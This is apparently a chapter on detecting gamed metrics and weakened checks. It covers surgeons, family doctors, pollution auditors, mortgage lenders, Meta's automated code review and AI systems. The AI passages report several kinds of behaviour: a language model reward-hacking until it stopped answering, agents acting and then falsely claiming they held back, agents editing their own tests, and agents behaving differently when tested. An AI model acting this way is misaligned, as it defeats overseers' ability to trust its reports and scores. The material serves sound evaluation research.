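Suppose surgeons operate on 60 healthier patients, 2 per cent of whom die, and 40 sicker ones, 10 per cent of whom die. Without surgery, 20 per cent of the sicker patients would die. If the surgeons turn away 20 of the sicker patients, the death rate after surgery falls from 5.2 to 4.0 per cent, but expected deaths among the original 100 patients rise from 5.2 to 7.2.

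People disagreed about whether report cards had led heart surgeons to avoid severely ill patients. Studies of New York's surgical records found large improvements in survival. But in one survey, 63 per cent of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery, and 59 per cent of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients. Other surveys found little effect on anyone's decisions.

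In *Is More Information Better*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) argued that the favourable studies were seriously limited because they followed only patients who had surgery. Their own study also followed elderly patients admitted to hospital with a heart attack, whether or not they later had surgery. Most bypass operations are planned, so surgeons can select patients for them, but a heart attack is an emergency, and patients are usually admitted to the first hospital they reach. The study used national records for 1987 to 1994 from Medicare, the American public insurance for the elderly. It compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states, and used hospital spending in the previous year to measure how ill patients already were.

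| Estimated effect of report cards | Bypass patients | All heart attack patients |
|---|---|---|
| Illness before treatment | Down 4 to 5% | No fall |
| Deaths within a year | Down about 1 percentage point | Up about 0.45 points, at the edge of statistical significance |
| Hospital spending in the following year | Up 6 to 8% | Up about 4% |

The first column roughly reproduces the favourable results of the earlier studies. But the surgeons were operating on healthier people, and survival did not improve across the at-risk population as a whole. The harm was concentrated among patients who had been in hospital during the year before their heart attack. Their rate of readmission with heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points, from 9.4 per cent, and their rate of repeat heart attacks rose by about 0.4 points, from 5.5 per cent. Healthier patients had more bypass operations and gained a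 little from them.

Dranove and colleagues also found a benefit that supporters had predicted. Severely ill patients became more likely to go to teaching hospitals, which were probably better equipped to treat them. The researchers still concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

Dranove and colleagues' case against the favourable studies is stronger than their case for net harm. In the main estimates, the share of sicker heart attack patients who had bypass surgery hardly changed, so surgeons' refusals to operate on them can't explain much of the damage. Dranove and colleagues point instead to delays and to fewer angioplasties, in which a doctor widens an artery with a balloon. They suggest that hospitals became more cautious about all invasive treatment of very ill people, which is plausible, but they did not observe those decisions. Heart attack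 patients made up only about a quarter of elderly bypass patients, so the results may not hold for the rest. The finding of harm is supported by two checks. The rise in heart failure among sicker patients remained when the researchers used only neighbouring states for comparison, and when they allowed New York and Pennsylvania a trend of their own.

Healthcare Economist's blog post *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012) cites Dranove and colleagues and a later study by Chen and Meinecke as evidence that publishing scores leads to both patient selection and better quality. This is a generous reading of Dranove and colleagues, who found worse outcomes overall. Selection and better quality can still occur together, and a death rate among surgical patients alone can't separate them.

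Selection doesn't always do much damage. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002), in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, studied an American job-training programme that judged local centres by how trainees fared soon after the course. As with Campbell's employment office, the obvious fear was creaming, or choosing the applicants who already looked likely to do well. They found that efficiency gains or losses from creaming were small, and that the short-term results used to judge the centres were weakly, and sometimes perversely, related to the programme's long-term effect on trainees. The second finding helps explain the first, because someone who would have found a job anyway makes a centre look good but gains little from the training. If people who look like good prospects gain no more and no less than others, choosing them inflates the score without changing how much good the training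 does.

### Doctors who excluded patients from their targets

In 2004 the UK introduced a scheme that paid family doctors for meeting quality targets. For each target, the payment depended on

patients who met the target ÷ (patients with the disease − patients excluded)

Doctors could exclude patients for several legitimate reasons, such as terminal illness or failure to respond to three invitations. Without exclusions, the scheme would have rewarded doctors for giving treatment that might harm patients.

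One target was for controlling blood pressure in patients with heart disease. Payment rose steadily as the ratio went from 25 to 70 per cent and then stopped rising. Suppose a practice has 100 such patients and 66 of them meet the target. If it excludes six of the others, its ratio becomes 66/94, or 70.2 per cent, and it earns the maximum without treating anyone else. At 2005/06 prices this would have been worth about £210 to an average practice, and there were 65 targets of this kind. A practice already at 75 per cent would have gained no extra payment by excluding six patients.

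Gravelle, Sutton and Ma (2008), in *Doctor Behaviour under a Pay for Performance Contract*, used this difference to test for gaming in 916 Scottish practices. They grouped practices by whether they were above or below the upper threshold in the scheme's first year, then compared the groups' exclusions in the second year. Grouping practices by their second-year position would have hidden the gaming, because practices that exclude many patients are more likely to finish above the threshold.

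Practices that had fallen short of the threshold excluded 8.55 per cent of patients in the second year. Gravelle and colleagues estimate that these practices would have excluded 7.25 per cent without the incentive, which implies that about one exclusion in seven was improper. Their abstract gives a smaller estimate of improper exclusions, 0.87 per cent of patients or roughly one exclusion in nine. Practices that had been above the threshold excluded fewer patients than those below it on 60 of the 65 targets. The difference was statistically significant on 36 of these, and significant in the opposite direction on two others.

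Some practices may have had patients who were harder to treat, which would explain why they missed the target in the first year and would justify more exclusions in the second. The researchers adjusted for poverty, ethnicity, illness and rural location to reduce the effect of such differences between practices. The version published in 2010 also reports differences in exclusion rates within the same practice, which are harder to explain by the kind of patients it serves. Identifying which exclusions were improper would require reading individual patients' notes.

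The doctors also did a lot of work for no extra pay, since practices above the upper thresholds in the second year could have treated 11.8 per cent fewer patients without losing income. Abolishing exclusions would remove protection for patients who should not have the treatment. A more proportionate response would be to check a random sample of exclusions, with more drawn from practices just short of a threshold.

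### A legal model that stopped answering

AI systems can also raise a score by leaving the task undone. *Better Call Reward* trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, with a reward based on the number of legal citations, the amount of legal jargon and the length of its writing. The reward did not depend on whether the model answered correctly, or answered at all. The researchers then tested the model on 320 yes-or-no legal questions.

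| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Properly formatted answers | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Accuracy when it gave an answer | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |

Coverage here is the share of properly formatted answers, and multiplying it by accuracy on answered questions (0.109 × 0.657) gives the 7.2 per cent. An evaluator who reported only accuracy on answered questions would have announced an improvement of 10 points. Even the 65.7 per cent accuracy means little, because it comes from about 35 answers and its margin of error runs from 49 to 79 per cent. On a smaller set of 84 questions, accuracy on answered questions fell from 54.2 to 20.0 per cent, but the second figure is based on only five answers, one of which was right.

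The researchers propose two measures to detect this kind of failure during training. Both use a "true reward" of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. The *rolling correlation* is the correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward over a moving window of recent outputs. In a healthy system it should be close to 1, and here it ended at −0.02. The *regret gap* measures how much the proxy has gained without a matching gain in the true reward:

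regret gap = rise in proxy reward − α × rise in true reward

The constant α converts one reward into the units of the other. The researchers estimate it from the first tenth of training, assuming the two rewards still move together then. The gap ended at about 1.1.

A rolling correlation near zero shows that the proxy does not track the true reward, but not that results are getting worse. The correlation was near zero for most of this run, so it did not clearly show when the model stopped answering. It can also miss a slow decline, because a correlation within a short window is not affected by changes in the averages from one window to the next.

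The regret gap depends on the proxy and true rewards rising together early in training, when the researchers estimate α. In this run, accuracy on the smaller test set fell from 50.0 to 33.3 per cent between steps 15 and 45 of 476, within the first tenth of training, while the proxy reward rose. If α comes out negative in such a case, a fall in the true reward makes the regret gap smaller instead of larger.

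A bigger problem for both measures is that the true reward falls only slightly when the model avoids questions. Before training, the model answered 50 per cent of the questions correctly and 40 per cent wrongly, for an average true reward of 0.10. Afterwards it answered 7.2 per cent correctly and 3.7 per cent wrongly, for an average of about 0.03. The model had almost stopped doing the task, yet the average true reward fell by only 0.07. This is because a wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds, so a model that is right barely more than half the time loses little by not answering. A chart of coverage would have shown the collapse far more clearly than either measure.

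The cause of the collapse is uncertain. The researchers instructed the model to put its answer on the last line and limited each output to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). The average output grew from 136 tokens near the start of training to about 250 in the second half. The model may have learned not to commit to an answer, or it may have reached the limit before giving one. The researchers say they can't tell from their data which explanation is right. Testing the same trained model with a higher limit could settle this, and would amount to following up the declined cases.

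In both cases the model gained reward without doing its task, but the remedies differ. If the limit cut off the answers, asking for the answer first might solve most of the problem. If the model learned to avoid committing to an answer, the reward has to penalise missing answers. The experiment used one model and one training run, so it is better evidence that such a collapse can happen than of how often it happens.

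### Testing whether a system declines the right tasks

Coverage measures how often a system declines, but not whether it declines the right cases. Many tests of AI agents don't measure this either. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite research in which an agent that always returned an empty response scored 38 per cent on τ-bench, a test of agents that use software tools, and beat GPT-4o. They also cite an observation that some tests of web-browsing agents give zero both to an agent that declines a task and to one that leaks the user's credit card details. Before relying on a test, evaluators can easily check whether it rewards empty responses by running a do-nothing agent through it.

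*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that penalises both too much and too little caution. The test has 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. In one task in each pair, the agent should do what the user asks. The other task differs in a single detail that makes going ahead wrong, such as a missing instruction, a broken tool or two records that contradict each other, so the agent should refuse or ask for clarification.

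An agent passes a pair only if it handles both versions correctly. An agent that always acts fails the second version of every pair, and one that always declines fails the first, so both score zero. An agent that ignores the content and acts at random with probability p passes a pair with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25 per cent.

The researchers tested 17 models, which scored between 33.0 and 59.5 per cent. On average, models correctly handled 80.6 per cent of the tasks they should have acted on and 59.1 per cent of those they should have declined. Models that did well on one kind of task did not necessarily do well on the other. A typical model was very slightly less likely to pass one version of a pair if it passed the other.

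The top two models had almost the same score for different reasons. Gemini 3.1 Pro acted correctly on 90.5 per cent of the tasks it should have done and declined 65.4 per cent of those it should have declined. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 76.5 and 79.0 per cent. The better choice depends on how many real tasks should be done. If 95 of every 100 should be, these rates would give about 89 correct decisions for Gemini and 77 for Claude. If only 5 should be, they would give about 67 and 79. As with systems A and B, either ranking could reverse if one kind of mistake is more harmful than the other.

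Liu and colleagues also looked at runs in which the agent should have declined. In 19.7 per cent of these runs, the agent went ahead and presented the result as if nothing were wrong. In another 17.8 per cent, it took no harmful action but did not tell the user that it had stopped, so the user might assume the work was done. In 2.6 per cent, it acted and then claimed to have held back. Some agents, for example, cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. An evaluator who read only the final messages would have counted the 2.6 per cent as successes, so the researchers also checked the log of each agent's actions.

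These results have limits. An automated pipeline wrote the tasks, although three human reviewers each judged at least 94 per cent of a sample of 100 pairs to be well designed. A language model judged the agents' final messages, and each agent attempted each task only once. The test checks whether an agent made the right decision about whether to act, not how well it completed the whole task. The scores may soon be out of date, since the newest models tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but the paired design can still be used with later models.

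An experiment with programming agents shows why testing only one side can mislead. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 reports from SWE-bench Verified of bugs that someone had already fixed. The agents should have left the code alone, but they made unnecessary changes in 35 to 65 per cent of cases. The researchers then told them to reproduce the bug first, and to fix it or stop if there was nothing to fix. The share of cases in which the agent correctly left the code alone rose from 60.5 to 88.5 per cent for GPT-5.4 mini and from 65.0 to 80.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

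The same instruction made the agents worse at handling bugs that an earlier attempt had failed to fix properly. On 150 such bugs, GPT-5.4 mini wrongly left the code alone in 93.6 per cent of cases, up from 77.3, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 81.3 per cent, up from 70.7. A team that tested the instruction only on fixed code and ordinary unfixed bugs would have missed this and adopted it as an improvement, because the agents' success rate on the unfixed bugs did not clearly change.

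## Testing whether savings came from weaker checks

A weaker check lowers both the cost and the reported fault rate, so the cut improves the figure a manager would use to spot problems with it.

The saving also looks bigger than it is. In the earlier example, halving the inspection time cut the number of faulty items that inspectors caught from 40 to 20 in every 1,000. If inspection used to cost £4 an item and now costs £2, and reworking a rejected item costs £30, then for every 1,000 items the firm saves £2,000 on inspection and £600 on rework, because inspectors send back 20 fewer items. Both savings appear in this month's accounts. The 20 extra faulty items go to customers, and the refunds come later, perhaps out of another department's budget. If each of those items costs the firm more than £130, the firm loses money overall.

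An evaluator can test whether savings came from weaker checks by comparing the checks used before and after the savings, running new work through the old check, planting known defects to see if the new check catches them, and having someone re-examine a random share of the work that passed. The first two usually take the least effort.

### Comparing the checks on paper and in practice

The evaluator starts with the dated record of the checks made before anyone began optimising, and compares it with what happens now.

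| What happened to the check | What the evaluator would find |
|---|---|
| Removed | A step in the old record has no counterpart today |
| Skipped | The step still exists, but a smaller share of the work goes through it |
| Shortened | Reviewers spend fewer minutes on each item |
| Loosened | The checklist, pass mark or software version is different |
| Handed to a cheaper reviewer | Junior staff, a contractor or a program now does the job |

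Skipped checks are easy to miss because the written procedure doesn't change. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a shrinking share of the code changes.

A check can also keep running when nothing depends on its findings. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A language model judged each test conversation, and an automatic gate decided whether it had passed. In one batch of 100 conversations, the gate failed none, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. In a batch of 220, the language model noted a suspected bug in 125 conversations, but the gate reacted only to crashes, missing replies and a few hard-coded rules, so the notes had no effect.

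The figures come from a single system, so they are weak evidence about other gates. But others can easily copy the test by following a few items that the check flagged and finding out whether anyone acted on them.

### Running new work through the old check

A change in the checks may be harmless. To find out how much it matters, the evaluator runs the same work through both versions. Here are the shares of attempted repairs that each version of the repair service's check would reject:

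| | Old check | New check |
|---|---|---|
| Old repairs (26.0% bad) | 20.8% | 10.4% |
| New repairs (17.4% bad) | 13.9% | 7.0% |

The service's monthly reports show the rejection rate falling from 20.8 to 7.0 per cent. Reading down either column shows that part of this fall is real. A smaller share of the attempted repairs is bad, because the service now avoids most of the hard tickets. Reading across either row shows the effect of the check, which now rejects half as many repairs from the same batch.

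The evaluator can fill in the four rejection rates without knowing which repairs were bad. But when the old check rejects a repair that the new one accepts, the old check may be wrong. For example, it might reject a repair for lacking a part that newer machines don't have. An independent expert should therefore judge a sample of the repairs on which the two checks disagree.

Rerunning the old check also can't expose faults it always missed. If repairers have learned what it overlooks, their bad work will pass both the old and new checks. Because appliances wear, the service would have to inspect each one with both checks on the same day.

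### Seeding known defects

Seeded defects measure a check's sensitivity directly. The evaluator mixes items with known faults into the normal work, without telling the inspectors which ones they are, and counts how many the check rejects.

Suppose the old check catches 40 of 50 seeded defects and the new one catches 20 of 50. The estimated sensitivity has fallen from 80 to 40 per cent. With so few defects, the 95 per cent interval (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples) runs from 67 to 89 per cent for the old check and from 28 to 54 per cent for the new one. The fall of 40 points has a margin of about 18 points either way, so the new check is clearly weaker, but it may not be exactly half as sensitive.

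By the formula used earlier for audits, about 20 defects per period would usually be enough to detect a fall as large as 80 to 40 per cent. Detecting a smaller fall, from 80 to 70 per cent, would take about 290 per period.

The result depends on which defects the evaluator plants. The language model in Zhang and colleagues' study was moderately good at catching faults visible in a single reply, such as an answer in the wrong language. It did much worse when the fault depended on something earlier in the conversation. In one test, a customer asked what was in the cart, mentioned a dairy allergy and told the agent to confirm the order anyway, so a reviewer had to remember what was in the cart to judge the agent's response. If all 50 seeded defects had been wrong-language replies, the check would have looked far stronger than it was. The evaluator should base the defects on past complaints and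 report sensitivity separately for each kind.

The seeded defects should also be rare enough that inspectors don't notice the increase. If 5 per cent of items are normally faulty, adding 50 seeded defects to a batch of 1,000 doubles the rate, and inspectors may become more alert. Spreading them over 5,000 items adds only one percentage point. Someone has to keep a list of the seeded items and remove any that pass inspection, so that none reach a customer.

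Software teams can automate this with *mutation testing*. A tool makes a small change to a copy of the program, called a mutant, and checks whether any test fails. Suppose a shop's program gives free delivery on orders of £50 or more, and the tool changes the rule to "more than £50". Tests with orders of £20 and £80 will still pass, so they miss the mutant, but a test with an order of exactly £50 will catch it. The share of mutants caught is an estimate of the tests' sensitivity.

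Counting how many mutants (copies of the program with a small deliberate error) the tests catch reveals a weakening that code coverage, the usual measure of test quality, misses. Coverage is the share of the program's lines that run during the tests. If a programmer, or an AI agent with permission to edit the tests, deletes the instructions that compare the program's answer with the right one, the same lines still run and coverage stays the same, but the tests catch fewer mutants. However, some mutants don't change what the program does, so no test could catch them. Small errors in existing code are also a poor stand-in for a feature that the programmer forgot to write.

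In a forensic laboratory, the equivalent is a *blind proficiency test*. In an open test, the examiner knows that a fingerprint comparison is a test and may take more time over it than usual. In a blind test, the police submit an invented case through the normal channels, so the examiner treats it like any other. This makes blind tests better for measuring everyday work, although open tests are better for measuring skill. If a laboratory cut its costs by giving examiners more cases, probably only a blind test would show the effect. Blind tests are harder to organise because the invented case needs convincing paperwork and someone has to keep the false evidence out of police records.

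### Estimating bad work from rejected work

Once the evaluator knows a check's sensitivity, the rejection rate becomes useful again. The method comes from medicine, where Rogan and Gladen, in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease. Their correction, applied to a check on work, is

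share of bad work = (share rejected − false rejection rate) / (sensitivity − false rejection rate)

where the false rejection rate is the share of good work that the check rejects.

The repair service's check never rejects a good repair, so the share of repairs that are bad equals the share rejected divided by the check's sensitivity. After the change, the check rejects 7.0 per cent of attempted repairs. A manager who assumes that its sensitivity is still 80 per cent would estimate that 8.7 per cent of repairs are bad. At the true sensitivity of 40 per cent, the share is 17.4 per cent. Since 26.0 per cent of repairs were bad before the change, the manager would think the improvement was about twice as large as it was.

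False rejections also affect the estimate. If the new check also rejected 5 per cent of good repairs, it would reject 11.1 per cent of all repairs. Dividing that rate by the sensitivity alone would overestimate the share of bad work at 28 per cent, instead of the correct 17.4 per cent given by the full formula.

The corrected figure is less certain than it looks, because the sensitivity is itself an estimate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that allows for this, for the case where a language model does the checking. Without their adjustments for small samples, and treating the false rejection rate as known to be zero, the margin of error is

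± 1.96 × √[r(1 − r)/n + b² × s(1 − s)/m] / s

where r is the share rejected out of n items, s is the sensitivity measured on m seeded defects, and b is the corrected share of bad work. With 700 repairs and 50 seeded defects, the estimate is 17.4 per cent, give or take 7.6 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the seeded defects, so even an unlimited number of repairs would only reduce the margin to 5.9 points.

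*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) reports a real example of the problem. The researchers used the correction to compare two versions of a test of language models, with 48 calibration cases for each. The corrected difference could have been anywhere from −15 to +20 percentage points, and they concluded it could not support a headline result.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction becomes unstable when the formula's denominator is small, as it is for a weak check. If a check catches 10 per cent of bad work and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of good work, a one-point change in the rejection rate moves the estimate by 20 points. Zhang and colleagues point out that nothing can be recovered from a check that rejects no work, like the gate in their study.

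The Rogan-Gladen correction has an advantage over prediction-powered inference, which needs the audited cases to be a random sample of the work, because seeded defects are not a random sample. Lee and colleagues show that the correction can remain unbiased when the calibration cases differ from the real ones, for instance in how much of the work is bad. But the check has to be as good at catching seeded defects as it is at catching real ones. If the seeded defects are easier to spot, the correction will understate the amount of bad work.

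### Re-examining work that has already passed

Re-examination avoids that assumption because it uses real faults. The evaluator draws a random sample of work that passed the check and has an independent expert examine it. The evaluator should mix in some rejected items so that the expert doesn't assume everything is sound.

At the repair service, 6.6 per cent of accepted repairs were bad before the change and 11.2 per cent afterwards. The second figure can also be used to calculate the check's sensitivity, the share of bad repairs it caught. After the change, the service accepted 651.2 repairs. If 11.2 per cent of them were bad, the check missed 73.2 bad repairs. It caught 48.8, so its sensitivity was 40 per cent.

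The drawback is the amount of work. To tell 11.2 per cent from 6.6 per cent reliably, the expert would have to re-examine about 580 accepted repairs from each period, compared with about 20 seeded defects. It would probably be sensible to seed defects first and re-examine a sample if the result was worrying.

A field experiment in Gujarat, in western India, shows how much re-examination can reveal. Highly polluting plants there have to submit an environmental audit every year, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported bad news risked losing a client. Auditors needed scientific qualifications, had to visit three times a year and could lose their licence for false reports. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, which suggested that some auditors weren't taking all the measurements.

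In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a reformed system for two years. The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings on unannounced visits, usually about ten days later. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy, paying the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

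Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 93 per cent of plants within the legal limit and 73 per cent just within it (between three-quarters of the limit and the limit). The repeat readings put 41 per cent within the limit and 19 per cent just within it. If the plants had been controlling their pollution to stay just within the limit, the repeat readings would have bunched there too.

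Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The reform cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at plants in the reformed one, so the difference did not come from hiring more honest people. Plants in the reformed system also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

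Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much the repeat readings would have achieved without the central payment or the random assignment. They argue that the parts depend on each other. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would stay valuable even with repeat readings. The reform didn't end false reporting. Under the new system, auditors still put 39 per cent of plants just within the limit for particles, while the repeat readings put 14 per cent there.

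### Mortgage lenders on either side of a credit score

When a check is stricter on one side of a fixed cutoff, the evaluator can compare cases just above and just below the cutoff, which should be almost identical apart from how strictly they were checked.

A well-known and disputed example comes from American mortgages. In the early 2000s, lenders sold many of their loans to investors, who would bear the loss if the borrower stopped paying. In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010) tested whether being able to sell a loan made lenders less careful about whom they lent to. They used the FICO score, which summarises a borrower's credit history and is higher for safer borrowers. As a rule of thumb, investors avoided loans to borrowers who scored below 620, so in theory a loan to someone with a score of 621 was easier to sell than a loan to someone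 with 619.

Keys and colleagues examined more than a million home loans made between 2001 and 2006. Among loans with little documentation, they found more than twice as many just above a credit score of 620 as just below it. The loans just above 620 had a default rate within two years that was roughly 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher, compared with an average of 5 per cent, even though their higher scores should have made them very slightly safer. Loans with full documentation showed a similar jump in numbers at a score of 600 but no clear difference in defaults. That fits the theory, because a lender who makes fewer inquiries misses less when the documents already contain the important facts.

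Bubb and Kaufman (2011), in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, agree that lenders checked borrowers less carefully above the credit score cutoff, but dispute the reason. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two largest buyers of mortgages, had told lenders to use such cutoffs when deciding how closely to examine an applicant. Lenders who followed these guidelines would have produced the same jump in defaults whether or not they expected to sell the loan.

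Bubb and Kaufman's strongest evidence is about the share of loans that lenders sold. Keys and colleagues' main dataset contained only sold loans, so it couldn't show whether this share jumped at 620. Bubb and Kaufman used data that included unsold loans, and found that the number of loans and the default rate both jumped at 620 and at 660, but the share sold did not.

Keys and colleagues also pointed to laws against predatory lending in Georgia and New Jersey, which made loans harder to sell. While the laws were in force, the jump in the number of loans at 620 shrank, and the difference in defaults changed too. Bubb and Kaufman reply that the laws were meant to reduce defaults directly, so defaults would have changed under either explanation. They also found the laws had no effect on the share of loans sold.

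The two sides did not settle the matter. Keys and his co-authors argued that their critics had combined two separate markets, one for loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and one for loans sold to private investors, and that this hid the jump in sales. Bubb and Kaufman answered that 18 per cent of the loans in one of their samples had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times. *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (Keys, Seru and Vig, 2012) used data on sold and unsold loans and again concluded that selling loans had affected lenders' checks on riskier borrowers with little documentation. The later journal version of *Securitization and moral hazard* maintained that the cutoffs can't be used to measure this effect.

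Bubb and Kaufman's objection seems strong enough that the jump in defaults at 620 should not count as proof that selling loans made lenders careless. The jump still shows that a check was weaker on one side of the cutoff and that more bad loans got through there. That is enough for an evaluator who only wants to know whether a check has weakened, but what to do about it depends on the cause. After the financial crisis, for example, American law required lenders or the firms that package loans to keep a 5 per cent stake in them, which would help only if selling the loans had been part of the problem.

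### Automated code review at Meta

Some organisations deliberately drop a check because they think it is wasted on safe work. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that lets some code changes go live without human review. Meta built it because each developer was producing 51 per cent more changes a month than a year earlier, and human reviewers were falling behind.

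How a change qualifies depends on where it came from:

- **Changes made by a fixed program**, such as one that reorganises code in a fully specified way, can go through without individual review, because people have already approved the program.
- **Changes written by AI** have to pass a set of fixed rules, a risk score and a review by a language model. The risk score predicts how likely a change is to cause a production incident, meaning a failure in the live service. AI tasks with a good safety record qualify if the change is among the safest 50 per cent, and others if it is among the safest 20 per cent. Repeated AI tasks also need a record of 60 days without an incident.
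- **Changes written by people** qualify by default only if they are among the safest 5 per cent and the author has a suitable role. They also have to pass the language model's review.

The language model accepts a change only if its confidence is at least 8 out of 10 and the type of change is on its safe list, such as removing unused code. Each part of the company can set its own risk threshold, and one part effectively ignores the risk score for automated changes and relies on the language model.

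RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and put 331,720 of them into use. Developers reverted the changes it reviewed at one third the rate of other changes, and production incidents occurred at one fiftieth the rate. But these figures compare changes that Meta selected for being safe with changes that it didn't.

Selection alone could explain a large difference in incident rates between flagged changes and the rest. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk score flags the riskiest 10 per cent of changes, which include 60 per cent of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes would then cause incidents at more than 13 times the rate of the rest, even if every change had the same review.

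A weaker check can therefore have a much better record. Suppose 2 of every 1,000 low-risk changes are faulty and an automated check misses 60 per cent of them, while 60 of every 1,000 other changes are faulty and human reviewers miss 20 per cent. The automated check lets through 1.2 faulty changes per 1,000, a tenth of the human reviewers' 12. But if human reviewers had checked the low-risk changes, they would have let through only 0.4 per 1,000.

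The paper's rates are out of all the changes that RADAR reviewed, including the 38 per cent that it did not put into use. If none of those could be reverted, and the comparison group contains only changes in use, the revert rate for the changes RADAR put into use would be a little over half that of other changes, not one third. The paper doesn't give enough detail to tell whether both conditions hold.

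In the study by Adams and colleagues, experts examined all the incidents, and a footnote appears to say that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. This is reassuring, but the experts knew how each case had turned out, and their review doesn't cover faults that have not yet caused an incident.

Meta also relaxed the risk threshold from the safest 25 per cent of changes to the safest 50 per cent, and reports that safety did not suffer. It gives reverts and incidents only as totals for all 535,290 changes, which could hide a problem among the newly admitted ones. Reporting results for the newly admitted changes separately would be more informative. So would comparing changes just inside the threshold with changes just outside it, as in the mortgage studies, because their risks should be similar but only those outside are certain to get human review.

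The most direct test would be for Meta to send a random share of the changes RADAR has approved to human reviewers, mixed with their ordinary work and with RADAR's approval hidden. The serious faults they found would show what the company loses by skipping human review. If Meta also sent a random sample of low-risk changes through human review alone and had experts examine what passed, it could compare the two checks on the same kind of work. Distinguishing a fault rate of 1 per cent from one of 2 per cent would take about 2,300 changes in each group. RADAR has reviewed as many as 25,000 changes in a day, so the sample would be a small part of its workload, though a large job for the reviewers.

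Adams and colleagues say that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%", but a time can't fall by more than 100 per cent. They may mean that changes reviewed by people took 330 per cent longer, which would be a reduction of about 77 per cent, or that those changes took 3.3 times as long, which would be a reduction of about 70 per cent. The median review time fell by a more believable 35 per cent. Neither reduction can be credited to automation alone, because low-risk changes would probably have been quicker to review anyway.

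### When removing a check is right

Checks cost money and delay good work, so an evaluator shouldn't treat every cut as a mistake. Removing a check is reasonable if it catches almost nothing, or if another check catches the same faults.

A check that rejects nothing may be missing faults, or there may be none to find. Deliberately seeding defects can show which is the case. If a check has rejected none of the last 1,000 items but catches 45 of 50 seeded defects, there are probably very few real faults. If it catches only 2 of the 50, it provides little protection and the firm could save money by dropping it, but someone should find out how many faults have been getting through.

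When there are two checks, the useful comparison is how many faults each catches that the other misses. Suppose that 100 faulty items arrive, and check A catches 80 of them and check B catches 50. If A also catches 48 of B's 50, removing B lets through only 2 more faults. If A misses 15 of B's 50, removing B lets through 15 more. Ordinary records often can't show this, because an item that A rejects never reaches B. The evaluator has to send a sample through both checks, even when A rejects an item, and seeded defects are convenient for this.

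The saving can then be compared with the cost of the extra faults. If removing B saves £1,000 and lets through 2 more faults, it is worth doing as long as each fault costs less than £500. With 15 more faults, the limit falls to about £67. A firm that makes brake parts would not accept either trade, because a single fault could cost it far more than £500.

Some checks also deter faults. The plants in Gujarat reduced their pollution once the audits became more accurate, so a count of the violations auditors found would have understated what the audits achieved. Faults may rise after a check is removed if people know that nobody is looking. It is safer to remove the check from a random part of the work first, and to keep re-examining a small sample of that work for as long as faults would take to appear.

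## Testing AI agents that can see or change their own tests

An AI agent that writes software often has the test in its working folder from the start, whereas a repairer may take months to learn what an inspector overlooks. The agent can read every test case, run the test any number of times and sometimes edit the file that determines whether it passed.

An agent that can see or change its own tests has several ways to raise its score without doing the job. It can fit its program to the visible test cases, so that the program handles those and little else. It can alter the tests or the scoring software. Or it can recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than it does in ordinary use. The first two leave traces in the code or in the log of the agent's actions, but the third may leave none.

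### Visible tests and held-out tests

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how far agents fit the visible cases. They set 30 programming tasks, the smallest of which took about 1,500 lines of code in a reference version and the largest, the core of an operating system, about 110,000. Each task has a written specification and two sets of tests. The agent can see the first set, in which each test checks one feature. It never sees the second, in which each test combines several features. For a database, one visible test might check that the program can join two tables and another that it can sort rows into groups, while a held-out test asks for both in a single query. The specification already requires such combinations, and the reference version passes both sets. The measure is

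gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests in most settings, so the visible score did little to distinguish good programs from bad ones. The held-out scores varied widely. To see how the largest gaps between visible and held-out scores depend on program size, the researchers fitted a line to the gap's 90th percentile, which only a tenth of runs exceed. The line rises by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code (the paper's abstract gives 28). The worst gap was 21 points in programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points in programs above 25,000 lines, which means passing every visible test and no held-out ones. Size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

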